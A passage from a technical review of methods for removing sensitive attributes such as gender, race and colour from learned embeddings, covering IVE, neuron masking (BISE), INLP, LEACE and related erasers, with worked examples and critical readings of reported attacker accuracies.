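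To bring gender leakage near chance, PCA truncation has to cut the vectors down to four components, which leaves too little for reliable recognition. FaRM and TEMPER, which use labels, preserve far more recognition performance at that level of leakage. TEMPER starts from PCA truncation and then trains against a gender classifier.

The controls look even better for ethnicity. With leakage of at most 27.5%, where chance is 25%, PCA truncation accepted 37.3% of genuine pairs without using ethnicity labels, while none of the ten earlier methods accepted more than 20.8%.

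Acceptance rates also depend heavily on the test. The figures in the table come from IJB-C, where a template may combine several photographs of a person, whereas RFW compares individual photographs. PCA truncation to 22 components accepts 82.3% of genuine pairs on IJB-C but only 24.3% on RFW, where IVE with the same number of coordinates accepts 27.6% and untreated vectors reach 96.8%. The RFW percentages are rough because just 12 pairs of different people determine the threshold, but that imprecision is far too small to explain a loss of about 70 points. Cutting vectors to a few dozen dimensions appears to lose little accuracy only when the system has plenty of images.

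### Voice, gaze, gait and typing

Faces are unusually well studied, and vectors from other sources can respond differently. In *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident*, Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues (2026) tested systems that recognise people by how they speak, move their eyes, walk or type. They applied IVE and three other removal methods to vectors, using 11 recognition models and nine data sets. The attacker was the strongest of four standard classifiers, which included a random forest and a neural network. They describe IVE as removing principal directions, which is closer to Multi-IVE than to deleting original coordinates.

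IVE worked best on voices and on one set of eye movements. For the voice model ECAPA-TDNN, accuracy at predicting gender fell from 86.1% to 75.6%, while the equal error rate rose only from 0.90% to 1.04%. For a second voice model, WavLM, gender accuracy fell from 94.8% to 77.6%, with a similarly small loss in recognition performance. On eye movements recorded in virtual reality, gender accuracy fell from 65.5% to 55.0% and recognition improved. These reductions are useful, but a classifier can still predict a speaker's gender from the voice vectors about three times out of four.

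On typing and touchscreen data, IVE often made recognition much less accurate. In one model that used both touch and motion sensors, IVE lowered gender accuracy from 63.5% to 55.4% but raised the equal error rate from 12.2% to 44.7%, close to the 50% that guessing would give. In a different typing model, tested on the KeyRecs data set, IVE raised the equal error rate from 21.8% to 37.8% and left gender accuracy unchanged at 66.7%.

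In several cases, attackers were more accurate after IVE than before. Gender accuracy rose from 65.8% to 70.8% for one gaze model and from 67.1% to 72.4% for one gait model. Deleting parts of a vector cannot add information about gender, so these increases must come from the attackers or from chance. The data sets are small, with 96 people for gaze and 53 for gait. On KeyRecs, every accuracy that Khan and colleagues report is a multiple of 1/42, which is consistent with a test set of 42 examples, where one example changes the accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. Small reductions in accuracy on such data are therefore no more reliable than small increases.

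Khan and colleagues point out that the amount of leakage does not predict how hard it is to remove. Voice vectors leaked the most and were the easiest to treat, whereas typing vectors leaked moderately and were the hardest. They attribute the difference to geometry. In voice vectors, they argue, gender has its own directions, which a method can delete while leaving identity intact. In typing vectors, the same timing and pressure signals reflect both who a person is and what their body is like, so any method that removes one damages the other. They recommend that auditors examine how the information is arranged before choosing a removal method.

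The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Khan and colleagues infer the geometry mostly from how well the removal methods worked, so the geometry cannot independently explain those results. They also did not test a label-free control or report how many directions IVE deleted in each case. Some of the difference between voice and typing could therefore reflect how much of the vector was left.

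Their results also suggest that IVE is part of the difficulty. On the touch and motion vectors for which IVE raised the equal error rate to 44.7%, PASS lowered gender accuracy from 63.5% to 56.9% and left the equal error rate unchanged at about 12.2%. An adversarially trained encoder and decoder lowered gender accuracy to 53.4%, with an equal error rate of 13.0%. On the ECAPA-TDNN voice vectors, it lowered gender accuracy to 52.1%, compared with 75.6% for IVE, again with almost no loss of recognition. Gender and identity may be entangled along the axes that IVE can delete and still be largely separable by a transformation that can mix those axes.

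## Learning a mask over neurons, filters and weights

IVE deletes entries from a finished vector. A mask can also act inside the network, where switching off one unit changes what later layers compute. There are too many combinations of units to try them all, so researchers learn the mask by gradient descent, the usual procedure for training networks, while keeping the network's weights frozen. Masks learned this way can make a model rely less on an attribute, but attackers can usually still read the attribute from the masked representation.

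### How to train a switch

Each unit gets a score, which training can raise or lower. A gate turns the score into 1 or 0 and multiplies the unit's output by it. The loss, which training tries to reduce, has two parts:

loss = error on the task label W + λ × information about the sensitive attribute Z

λ sets how much the second part counts. Gradient descent computes how a small change in each score would change the loss, then moves the score in the direction that reduces the loss. This fails with an on/off gate. If a gate is open whenever its score is at least zero, lowering the score from 0.30 to 0.29 leaves the gate open and the loss unchanged, so the gradient is zero and the score never moves.

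One remedy is the *straight-through estimator*. The network uses the hard gate to compute its output, but the gradient is calculated as if the gate passed the score through unchanged. Suppose a score is 0.05, so the gate is open, and the gradient is 2, so lowering the gate's value would reduce the loss. With a step size of 0.1, the score drops by 0.2 to −0.15 and the gate closes. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013), which credits the idea to a lecture by Hinton, reports that this gradient is biased. It has the right sign for a single layer of units, but not necessarily when it passes back through several. A mask learned deep inside a network may therefore not be the best one available.

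The other remedy makes the gate random and slightly soft. Louizos (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, proposed the *hard-concrete distribution* for this purpose. At each training step, the computer draws a random number u between 0 and 1 for every gate and computes the gate's value z in two stages:

s = σ( [log u − log(1 − u) + log α] / β )

z = min(1, max(0, s(ζ − γ) + γ))

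Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and α is learned and controls how likely the gate is to open. The other three parameters are fixed, and *L0onie* (2022) lists their usual values as γ = −0.1, ζ = 1.1 and β = 2/3. The second line stretches s to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so the gate is often exactly 0 or 1. When log α = 0, each happens in about 17% of draws, and the rest fall in between.

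Because z changes smoothly with α over most of its range, gradient descent can adjust α. The chance that a gate is not fully closed also has a simple formula:

P(z > 0) = σ( log α − β log(−γ/ζ) )

Adding up each gate's probability of being open gives the expected number of open gates, which the loss can penalise directly to keep the mask small. After training, a fixed gate computed from α replaces each random one.

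### BISE, step by step

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) presents Bias-Invariant Subnetwork Extraction (BISE), which searches a trained network for a subnetwork that can do the task without relying on a misleading attribute.

One of its test cases is BiasedMNIST, a set of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. The digit is the task label and the colour serves as the sensitive attribute. Each digit has its own background colour in 99% of its training images, so a network can do well on them by using the colour instead of the shape. In the test images, colour and digit are unrelated, so a network that relies on colour makes mistakes.

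BISE gives a score m to each neuron or filter (a unit of an image network that responds to one kind of pattern). The digit network has 531,210 weights but only 240 scores. A gate is open when σ(m/τ) is at least 0.5, where τ is a *temperature* that falls during training. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Set every score to 0, which leaves every gate open, and the temperature to 1.
2. Attach an auxiliary classifier with a single layer to the representation, and train it for 50 passes through the data to predict the attribute.
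3. For each batch of examples, adjust the scores to reduce the loss, and adjust the auxiliary classifier to predict the attribute better.
4. After every ten passes, halve the temperature and train the auxiliary classifier alone for another 50 passes.
5. Stop when the temperature drops below 0.001, which takes ten halvings, and keep the gates as they are.

The task part of the loss gives extra weight to the rare examples in which the attribute is misleading. With C classes and a share ρ of examples in which digit and colour match, the weights are:

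matching example: 1 / (Cρ)

conflicting example: (C − 1) / (C(1 − ρ))

For ten digits and ρ = 0.99, a matching image has a weight of about 0.1 and a conflicting one has a weight of 90. The conflicting images make up 90% of the total weight, the same share as if colours were random.

The attribute part is the mutual information between the auxiliary classifier's guesses and the true attribute. De Moura Matos and colleagues justify it with a bound that holds if the auxiliary classifier is perfect. Its guesses then contain at least as much information about the attribute as the network's task predictions do, so reducing the information in the guesses should limit the information in the predictions. They acknowledge that they can't ensure a perfect classifier. The condition fails as soon as the mask begins to work, because the auxiliary classifier then makes mistakes. A one-layer classifier may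 also miss nonlinear patterns from the start.

Lowering the temperature τ affects the gradient. If the gradient passes through σ, as the formula suggests, a score m well away from zero barely moves once τ is small, and its gate settles. Lowering τ does not itself open or close any gate, because σ(m/τ) is at least 0.5 exactly when m is at least 0, whatever the temperature. The exact schedule matters little, since stopping at temperatures between 0.1 and 0.0001 gave accuracies of 95.9% to 96.1%.

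### What BISE achieves

The table shows accuracy on test data in which the attribute does not predict the task label. For CivilComments, a collection of online comments, it instead shows accuracy on the group where accuracy is lowest. "Fine-tuned" means the remaining weights were trained further on the same biased data, with the same weighting of examples.

| Task and misleading attribute | Original | Masked | Masked and fine-tuned | Best other method |
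|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit, colour (ρ = 0.99) | 88.9 | 96.1 | 98.1 | 98.1 |
| Digit, colour (ρ = 0.997) | 66.1 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.3 |
| Object, image corruption (ρ = 0.95) | 47.2 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 51.1 |
| Object, image corruption (ρ = 0.995) | 22.0 | 21.9 | 34.2 | 30.0 |
| Blond hair, gender | 76.5 | 89.7 | 91.8 | 91.4 |
| Digit, two colours | 58.2 | 60.3 | 70.6 | 73.1 |
| Toxic comment, mention of identity | 59.6 | 80.4 | 81.0 | 80.4 |

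Switching units off is often enough to raise accuracy substantially. On the hair-colour task, which uses celebrity photographs, the mask removed about two thirds of the network's parameters and raised accuracy by 13 points. Making a network smaller does not generally have this effect. When De Moura Matos and colleagues removed filters from the digit network at random, accuracy fell quickly, and when they removed the filters with the smallest weights, accuracy never exceeded that of the original network.

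The gains are smaller where the original network learned little except the misleading attribute. When digit and colour matched in 99.9% of training images, the original network scored 10.0%, no better than guessing. The mask raised this only to 15.7%, while fine-tuning raised it to 60.5%. A mask can only select among features the network already has, so it can't create a detector for shapes the network never learned. Fine-tuning can, but it gives up the advantage of leaving the weights unchanged. *SWiFT* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives up this advantage too, because its "soft mask" controls how far fine-tuning moves each weight.

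Some of the figures also depend on unbiased data. Where an unbiased validation set was available, De Moura Matos and colleagues used it to choose the best mask found during training. On CivilComments, the chosen mask reached 80.4%, while the last mask, which needs no validation data to select, reached only 67.9%. BISE can work without labels for the misleading attribute. One experiment replaced them with the predictions of a second network trained for a single pass, on the theory that networks learn the misleading attribute first. Accuracy on the hair-colour task was then 87.5%, though this is an average over the three best runs.

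The attribute penalty in the loss added almost nothing to accuracy. On the digits with ρ = 0.99, weighting the examples gave 96.0% without the penalty and 96.1% with it. The penalty without the weighting gave 91.1%, slightly less than the 91.9% with neither. The mask improves accuracy mainly because the loss rewards correct answers on conflicting examples. This encourages the network to stop using colour, but colour can remain in the representation.

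Masking did not remove all the colour information. De Moura Matos and colleagues trained new classifiers to predict colour from the original and the masked representation, using images in which colour and digit were unrelated, so the digit's shape gave no clue. Accuracy fell from 97.6% before masking to 82.1% after it, still far above the 10% expected from guessing. Colour can remain in any part of the representation to which the final, digit-predicting layer gives little weight, because that layer stays frozen. The masked network therefore comes much closer to the fairness aim than to the privacy aim.

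This was the only test with fresh attackers. On the other benchmarks, De Moura Matos and colleagues measured only task performance, so the 13-point gain on the hair-colour task does not show whether gender became harder to read from the masked vectors. The colour result suggests that an attacker would still succeed.

### Earlier masks over a language model

Five years earlier, Zhang, van de Meent and Wallace (2021), in *Disentangling Representations of Text by Masking Transformers*, had trained masks with the straight-through estimator and tested them with new attackers. They learned two masks at once for the language model BERT. For film reviews, one mask was meant to keep sentiment (whether the review was positive) and the other genre. The masks covered the last six layers and acted on either individual weights or hidden units.

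Their loss contains no classifier for the unwanted attribute. It compares three texts at a time. Texts 0 and 1 have the same sentiment but different genres, while texts 0 and 2 have the same genre but different sentiments. Writing r for a text's vector under the sentiment mask, the loss is:

max( ‖r₀ − r₁‖ − ‖r₀ − r₂‖ + 2, 0 )

The sentiment mask's loss is zero only when the two reviews with the same sentiment are closer together than the two of the same genre by at least 2. The genre mask's loss is the same with sentiment and genre swapped. Another term penalises overlap between the masks, and classifiers for sentiment and genre help to train their respective masks.

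In the training data, 85% of the reviews were positive reviews of dramas or negative reviews of horror films. The attackers were small neural networks trained on other reviews, in which sentiment and genre were unrelated. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment on tweets, with toxicity as the task and the author's race as the attribute. The table gives accuracy on the task and the attacker's accuracy at predicting the attribute, where guessing gives 50%.

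| Version of BERT | Sentiment | Attacker on genre | Toxicity | Attacker on race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 82.3 | 81.5 | 68.2 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 87.5 | 85.5 | 70.4 | 93.0 |
| Adversarially trained | 86.8 | 80.3 | 70.2 | 67.0 |
| Masked hidden units | 88.0 | 79.0 | 71.4 | 63.5 |
| Masked weights | 88.0 | 72.0 | 70.4 | 59.8 |

Fine-tuning on the correlated tweets made race much easier to predict, whereas the masks made it harder without hurting task performance. Masking weights removed more sensitive information than masking units, probably because it allows finer changes. Deleting some of a unit's incoming weights can change what the unit computes, while closing its gate removes its output entirely. An attacker could still identify the genre of 72% of reviews.

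The race figures are harder to interpret because papers disagree about where the labels came from. Zhang and colleagues describe race as self-reported, but a later paper that used the same collection of tweets says that a statistical model assigned the labels from dialect. If so, the attacker was partly detecting dialect.

### Subnetworks for each attribute

That later paper, by Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues (2022), in *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks*, addressed a practical problem. A permanent mask removes gender from every input, but a question about pregnancy may need it. Their method, ModDiffy, therefore stores the removal of each attribute as a separate correction that the operator can add or leave out:

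corrected weights = θ + m ⊙ w

θ stands for the model's original weights, w for the corrections, and m for a hard-concrete mask that sets most of the corrections to zero (⊙ means multiplication entry by entry). In the main experiments with BERT, at most 1% of the weights had a correction. Unlike the masks described so far, this one does not switch off parts of the original model, which can return to its earlier state at any time.

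Each correction is trained to preserve task performance while preventing a classifier from predicting the attribute. The corrections can be trained after the model (post-hoc) or together with it (parallel). Hauzenberger and colleagues then trained five new classifiers to predict the attribute from the resulting vectors and reported the best one's balanced accuracy.

For a model that predicts people's occupations from short biographies, the post-hoc correction reduced the attacker's accuracy on gender from 67.2% to 61.6%. The parallel version reduced it to 53.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For dialect in tweets, the post-hoc version reduced the attacker's accuracy more, from 93.0% to 66.0%, compared with 75.4% for the parallel version. Task accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

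These results depend heavily on the training objective. When Hauzenberger and colleagues replaced the classifier with a penalty on the distance between the groups' distributions, the post-hoc correction only reduced the attacker's accuracy on dialect to 91.1%.

The researchers also combined corrections on a third data set, which contains tweets labelled with the author's gender and age group. Without any correction, attackers predicted gender with 70.4% accuracy and age with 53.6%, where guessing among the five age groups gives 20%. In the post-hoc version, adding the separately trained gender and age corrections lowered these figures to 57.7% and 32.0%, about the same as each correction achieved alone for its own attribute. The two therefore did not interfere much, although accuracy on the task fell from 93.5% to 92.3%. A single correction trained on both attributes lowered the attackers'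 accuracy further, to 52.6% for gender and 30.9% for age.

The true leakage may be higher than these figures because Hauzenberger and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, tried only one kind of attacker. Their new attackers were two-layer networks, the same type that the corrections had been trained to defeat.

### A mask that decides where to add noise

A mask can also locate an attribute without deleting anything. Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, use one to protect text embeddings, the vectors that search systems store in place of documents. In an *inversion attack*, someone who obtains such a vector tries to reconstruct the text. Their method, SPARSE, lets the user name a private concept, such as diseases, and then works in three steps:

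1. Collect sentences that mention the concept, and make a copy of each with the relevant words removed.
2. Train a hard-concrete mask over the embedding's dimensions, together with a classifier that tries to tell the originals from the copies using only the masked vector. A penalty on the number of open gates is meant to keep only the dimensions that matter for the concept.
3. Add random noise to every embedding, with more noise in the dimensions that the mask selected.

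The mask's training objective is the opposite of BISE's, since it rewards the mask for keeping information about the private concept. The probability density of the noise vector n is proportional to:

exp( −ε √(Σ nᵢ² / mᵢ) )

A smaller ε means more noise overall, and a larger mask value mᵢ means more noise in dimension i. Tsai and colleagues rescale the mask so that its values average 1, and add 0.000001 to each value to avoid dividing by zero.

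This noise comes with a mathematical guarantee. For any two embeddings x and x′, no output is more than e^(ε·d) times as likely to come from x as from x′, where d is the distance between them:

d = √(Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² / mᵢ)

The guarantee is strong only in the dimensions that the mask selected. Where the mask is zero, the tiny constant multiplies every difference by 1,000. With ε = 10, a difference of 0.01 in a dimension with a mask value of 1 gives a factor of e^0.1, or about 1.1, so the two outputs are hard to tell apart. The same difference in a dimension with a mask value of zero gives a factor of e^100, which is effectively no protection. If the concept is spread over dimensions that the mask left out, the guarantee does little to hide it.

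Tsai and colleagues tested the protected embeddings with three attacks, retraining every attack on each defence's output. Vec2text and GEIA reconstruct whole sentences, and MLC predicts which words the text contained. The table gives the percentage of sensitive words that each attack recovered from the STS12 sentence dataset with ε = 10. Uniform noise doesn't depend on the concept, so it serves as a control that uses no labels.

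| Attack | No protection | Uniform noise | SPARSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2text | 60.1 | 22.3 | 19.3 |
| GEIA | 25.3 | 20.6 | 15.8 |
| MLC | 53.2 | 32.7 | 29.6 |

Noise of any kind provides most of the protection against Vec2text. The mask adds three percentage points of protection and keeps the embeddings more useful. Their score for judging sentence similarity was 74.3 without protection, 65.3 with SPARSE and 60.7 with uniform noise. The mask helped more with clinical notes, where recovery of words for the patient's sex fell from 88.4% to 43.4% with uniform noise and to 28.5% with SPARSE.

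The advantage shrinks as the noise gets weaker, and it reverses on another collection, STS14. With ε = 30, attackers recovered 14.7% of sensitive words from embeddings protected by SPARSE and 11.2% from those with uniform noise. Vec2text was the strongest attack on unprotected embeddings, but MLC, a much simpler network, recovered the most from protected ones. Since Tsai and colleagues used Vec2text by default, their other results may understate the leakage.

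Counting recovered words also misses some of what an attacker can learn. In one example from the clinical notes, the defence was meant to hide the word "coronary" in a sentence about a man with coronary disease and an earlier heart attack. The attack on the protected embedding produced a sentence about a man with a heart attack and congestive heart disease. Tsai and colleagues count this as a successful defence because the word is missing, but the reconstruction still reveals that the patient had a heart condition.

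## Projecting out linear directions

A mask can only switch off individual units, but an attribute often lies along a direction that mixes many of them, as in the earlier example with 512 coordinates. A projection can remove such a direction. Researchers can prove that this works against linear classifiers, but nonlinear classifiers can often still recover the attribute.

### A mask on rotated axes

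Let u be a direction, written as a vector of length one. The projection that removes u from a vector x is

r(x) = x − (u · x) u

where the dot product u · x measures how far x extends along u. If u = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), then u · x = 2, and the result is (2, 1) − 2(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along u.

The same result comes from rotating the axes until the first one points along u, applying the mask (0, 1, 1, …, 1), and rotating back. Multi-IVE also masks rotated axes, but only those found by PCA. The methods below use the labels to find the direction.

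### Iterative Nullspace Projection

A linear classifier computes a weighted sum w · x and compares it with a threshold. If someone removes the direction w from every vector, the sum is zero for everybody and the classifier is useless. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, built a method on this idea, called Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP). The nullspace of a classifier is the set of vectors for which its weighted sum is zero. INLP works as follows:

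1. Train a linear classifier to predict the sensitive attribute from the vectors.
2. Remove the direction of its weights from every vector.
3. Train a new classifier on the result, remove its direction too, and continue until no linear classifier beats guessing the most common group.

The directions from different rounds are at right angles, so the rounds combine into one projection that can also be applied to new vectors. With two groups, each round removes one dimension.

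A small example shows why one round is not enough. Suppose two equally large groups of vectors have two coordinates. Within each group, both coordinates have variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The group means differ by 1.2 on the first coordinate and not at all on the second. The best linear classifier still uses the second coordinate, because subtracting 0.8 times its value cancels much of the random variation in the first. The classifier's weights are (1, −0.8), and it is right 84% of the time.

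INLP removes that direction. The remaining direction, (0.8, 1), still contains part of the first coordinate, and a new classifier is right 61% of the time. A second round removes this direction too, leaving nothing. Deleting the first coordinate instead would have removed the whole difference in one step and kept the second coordinate.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors. They labelled words as male or female by their position along the line from "she" to "he", and took the 7,500 most extreme words at each end. A linear classifier separated them perfectly, as expected, because the labels came from a direction in the vectors. After 35 rounds of INLP, the classifier's accuracy was 49.3%. Ten rounds of INLP, which learns its directions from data, lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten directions chosen by hand, such as the difference between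 "woman" and "man", lowered it only to 80.7%.

A neural network with one hidden layer still recovered the labels with 85.0% accuracy after all 35 rounds. A support vector classifier with a curved boundary did no better than chance.

INLP can also reduce accuracy on the main task. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 300 rounds of it on BERT's vectors of short biographies, with each round using the biographies of people in one profession. Accuracy at predicting the profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

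They concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. But the two-coordinate example suggests that some of INLP's rounds were necessary only because of how it picks directions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) repeated the gender experiments with a single projection, along the difference between the two groups' means. That projection protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed fewer of the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words.

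### R-LACE: a game against the best classifier

INLP finds the best classifier and then deletes its direction. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, instead look for the projection that leaves even the best classifier with a high loss. They describe the search as a game between a linear predictor with weights θ and a projection P that may remove only k directions:

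min over θ · max over P · of the sum of loss( zₙ, θ · P xₙ )

Here xₙ is the vector of person n, and zₙ is that person's value of the attribute. If the predictor is a least-squares regression, the exact solution to the game is to remove the covariance between the vectors and the attribute. In the two-coordinate example, this means removing the first coordinate.

For classification, Ravfogel and colleagues found no such formula, so their method, R-LACE, searches by gradient descent. A blend of two projections is usually not a projection, which makes it hard to move smoothly from one to another. R-LACE therefore allows blends, which act as soft masks on rotated axes and weaken some directions without deleting them. It alternates between improving the predictor and changing P to make the predictor worse, and then moves P to the nearest permitted blend.

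### When every linear predictor fails

*LEACE* (2023) replaced the search with a formula, after working out exactly when linear predictors fail. A representation x *linearly guards* the attribute Z if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor b + w · x has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. A loss is convex if the loss of the average of several predictions is never greater than the average of their losses. Squared error and the log loss of logistic regression are convex, but the number of wrong answers is not.

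The paper proves that a representation linearly guards Z exactly when every group has the same mean vector. One half of the proof starts from equal means. Because the loss is convex, any linear predictor's average loss over a group is at least what it would be if everyone in the group received the group's average prediction, which is b + w · (group mean). Because the means are equal, this average prediction is the same for every group, so the predictor does no better than a constant.

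The other half is easiest to see with two groups coded 0 and 1. If a share p of people have Z = 1, and the group means are m₁ and m₀, then

Cov(x, Z) = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)

so the covariance is zero exactly when the means are equal. Suppose they are not equal. Then some weighted sum s = w · x has a nonzero covariance with Z, and the best linear regression of Z on s has an expected squared error of

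Var(Z) − Cov(s, Z)² / Var(s)

The best constant guess has a larger error, Var(Z). Since a linear predictor beats the constant on one convex loss, the representation does not linearly guard Z.

Removing one direction is therefore always enough for two groups, and removing k − 1 directions is enough for k groups. For a continuous attribute such as age, the guarantee from zero covariance covers only least-squares regression.

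### LEACE: the smallest sufficient change

Many transformations make the group means equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the vectors least:

r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(+1/2) (x − μ)

- μ is the mean of all the vectors.
- Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together.
- Σ^(+1/2) is the inverse of the square root of Σ, or a substitute for the inverse (the pseudoinverse) where some direction has no variation. Multiplying by it *whitens* the data, so that every direction has variance 1 and no two entries are correlated.
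- P is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened directions that covary with the attribute. With two groups, there is only one such direction.
- Σ^(1/2) undoes the whitening.

LEACE therefore whitens a vector, isolates the part associated with the attribute, converts that part back to the original units and subtracts it. For two groups and an invertible Σ, writing c for Cov(x, Z), the formula simplifies to

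r(x) = x − c · [ cᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ] / [ cᵀ Σ⁻¹ c ]

The first bracket is the score of a least-squares linear classifier. INLP would remove the direction of that classifier's weights, whereas LEACE uses the score to set how far it moves the vector along c, the line between the group means.

In the two-coordinate example, with the overall mean at zero, LEACE replaces the first coordinate with its best linear estimate from the second, which is 0.8 times the second. The average squared change is 0.72. Setting the first coordinate to zero also makes the means equal, but the average squared change is 1.36.

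"Least" refers to this average squared distance, compared across all transformations that multiply the vector by a matrix and add a constant. LEACE still makes the least change if the distance weights some directions more than others, so nobody has to choose the weights. But LEACE does not use the task label, so the smallest change to the vectors may not be the one that harms the task least.

The smaller change helps when a model trained on the original vectors has to use the treated ones without retraining. It does not preserve more information than deleting the mean difference. In the example, both treated vectors depend only on the second coordinate, so a classifier trained from scratch could do equally well with either.

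LEACE can also make a vector longer, which an orthogonal projection never does. When the researchers applied it at every layer of a language model, the vectors at some layers grew until the model's output was no longer a valid number. They solved this by blending LEACE with an orthogonal projection.

LEACE removes far fewer dimensions than INLP when an attribute has many values. When researchers used INLP to remove information about 18 parts of speech from BERT's vectors, 20 rounds removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than chance. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. On vectors of biographies, LEACE was the only method that reduced a linear classifier for gender to chance. R-LACE came close but took about a hundred times as long. With LEACE, accuracy at predicting profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

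### What equal means leave behind

Suppose a vector has a single coordinate x, which is normally distributed around zero in two equally common groups, with a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 3 in the other. The means are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing. With enough data, logistic regression gives everyone a 50% probability of belonging to each group.

But a value far from zero probably comes from the wider group. The two groups are equally likely where their densities are equal:

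e^(−x²/2) = (1/3) e^(−x²/18)

Solving this gives x² = (9/4) ln 3, or |x| ≈ 1.57. The rule "wider group if |x| > 1.57" is right for 88% of the narrower group and 60% of the wider one, or about 74% of people overall. A small neural network can learn this rule. So can a linear classifier given x² as an extra input, because x² averages 1 in the narrower group and 9 in the wider one.

Even a one-sided rule, "wider group if x > 1.57", is right 62% of the time. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns convex losses rather than accuracy. A classifier trained in the usual way would not find that threshold. He et al. make a related point about AUROC, which is that a linear score can still rank one group above the other when the groups have equal means.

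The difference also matters for fairness. If x were a score for job applicants and an employer invited everyone above 1.57, it would invite 30% of the wider group and 6% of the narrower one, although both groups have the same average score.

Real face vectors behave much like the example. Öztürk and colleagues applied LEACE to their 512-entry vectors and trained new attackers to predict gender. The table gives the attackers' balanced accuracy.

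| Attacker | No removal | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (linear) | 65.1 | 48.0 |
| Neural network | 95.8 | 96.0 |

After LEACE was applied, the linear attacker did no better than chance, but the neural network did as well as before. Its slight improvement presumably comes from random differences in training.

Combining LEACE with PCA truncation did not help either. The neural network's accuracy at predicting gender was within one percentage point of its accuracy after truncation alone. INLP did little better than LEACE. With up to 20 rounds of INLP, the strongest attacker always scored at least 92%.

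### Why the guarantee is only approximate for new people

LEACE makes the group means equal in the data used to fit it. Sample means differ slightly from population means, so a small difference between the group means remains for people outside that data.

Its size is easiest to estimate in whitened units, where every direction has variance 1. Suppose that the eraser's developer has n labelled vectors with d entries, and that a share p of them have the trait. The difference between the two sample means is off by a random error with variance 1/(n p(1 − p)) in each of the d dimensions. LEACE removes the direction of the estimated difference, but the errors in the other d − 1 dimensions remain as real differences between the groups:

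squared remaining difference ≈ (d − 1) / (n p(1 − p))

He and colleagues use this approximation as a rough guide to how much a linear attacker could still learn. With 512 entries, two equally large groups and 10,000 people, the formula gives a squared difference of 0.20, so the groups are about 0.45 standard deviations apart. If the vectors are normally distributed within each group, the best linear classifier would be right 59% of the time with 10,000 people, 53% with 100,000 and 51% with a million. These are upper limits, because an attacker can only estimate the remaining direction from data.

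Larger vectors and rarer traits make the problem worse. If only 1% of people have the trait, the squared difference is about 25 times as large as with groups of equal size. Several photographs of one person also help less than the same number of photographs of different people, because they aren't the independent examples the formula assumes.

This error helps explain why linear attackers in He and colleagues' tests still did slightly better than chance on new people. New people may also come from a different population, a problem that more data cannot fix. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that INLP, too, depends on a large training set drawn from the same distribution as the data it will be applied to.

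### Regressing the attribute out of chest X-rays

An eraser that is given each person's attribute can avoid the sampling error. Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023) used such a method in *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings* to remove age, sex and race from embeddings of chest X-rays.

They arrange the vectors in a table E with one row per image, and the patients' attributes in a table A with the same rows. For each column of E, they fit a linear regression that predicts its values from the attributes, and keep only the residual, the part that the regression can't explain:

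E′ = E − A (AᵀA)⁻¹ Aᵀ E

If sex is the only attribute and the regression includes a constant, this subtracts the women's average vector from each woman's vector and the men's average vector from each man's.

The orthogonalisation that Weber and colleagues use computes each correction from the patient's attributes, which determine the average to subtract. A hospital using it would therefore need the age, sex and race of every patient whose vector it releases, including new patients. LEACE needs these attributes only for the fitting data, because it computes the correction for a new vector from the vector itself.

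The extra information allows a smaller change. In the two-coordinate example, orthogonalisation moves each person's first coordinate by 0.6, so the average squared change is 0.36, half that of LEACE. *LEACE* proves that no method can give zero covariance with a smaller change, and calls this method Oracle LEACE.

For new images, Weber and colleagues refit the regression using those patients' attributes. This makes the group means equal in every released batch, whatever the size of the original training set. But a patient's treated vector then depends on who else is in the batch, and the estimated averages are unreliable when the batch is small. They suggest at least ten examples for each attribute. With a single image, the regression fits the vector perfectly, so the treated vector is all zeros.

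They tested the method on two public collections of X-rays, MIMIC and CheXpert, with vectors from three kinds of model. Before they applied it, the attributes clearly influenced diagnoses. A classifier trained on one model's MIMIC vectors gave Black patients about half the odds of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) that it gave White patients, after adjustment for age and sex. A linear classifier could predict sex from the same vectors with an AUROC of 0.979.

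After treatment, the estimated influence of every attribute on the diagnoses was exactly zero, and the AUROC for sex was 0.507. The average AUROC for the diagnoses fell only from 0.789 to 0.778. On CheXpert, it rose for one of the models, from 0.710 to 0.723.

The drop in leakage does not support the paper's broader conclusion that nobody can predict age, sex and race from the treated vectors. Weber and colleagues measured the attributes' influence with the same kind of linear regression that the method had just subtracted, so the measured influence had to be zero. The classifiers for sex and race were also linear, and the treatment had made the group means equal even in the test images. A linear classifier's score then has the same average in every group, which gives it little basis for telling the groups apart.

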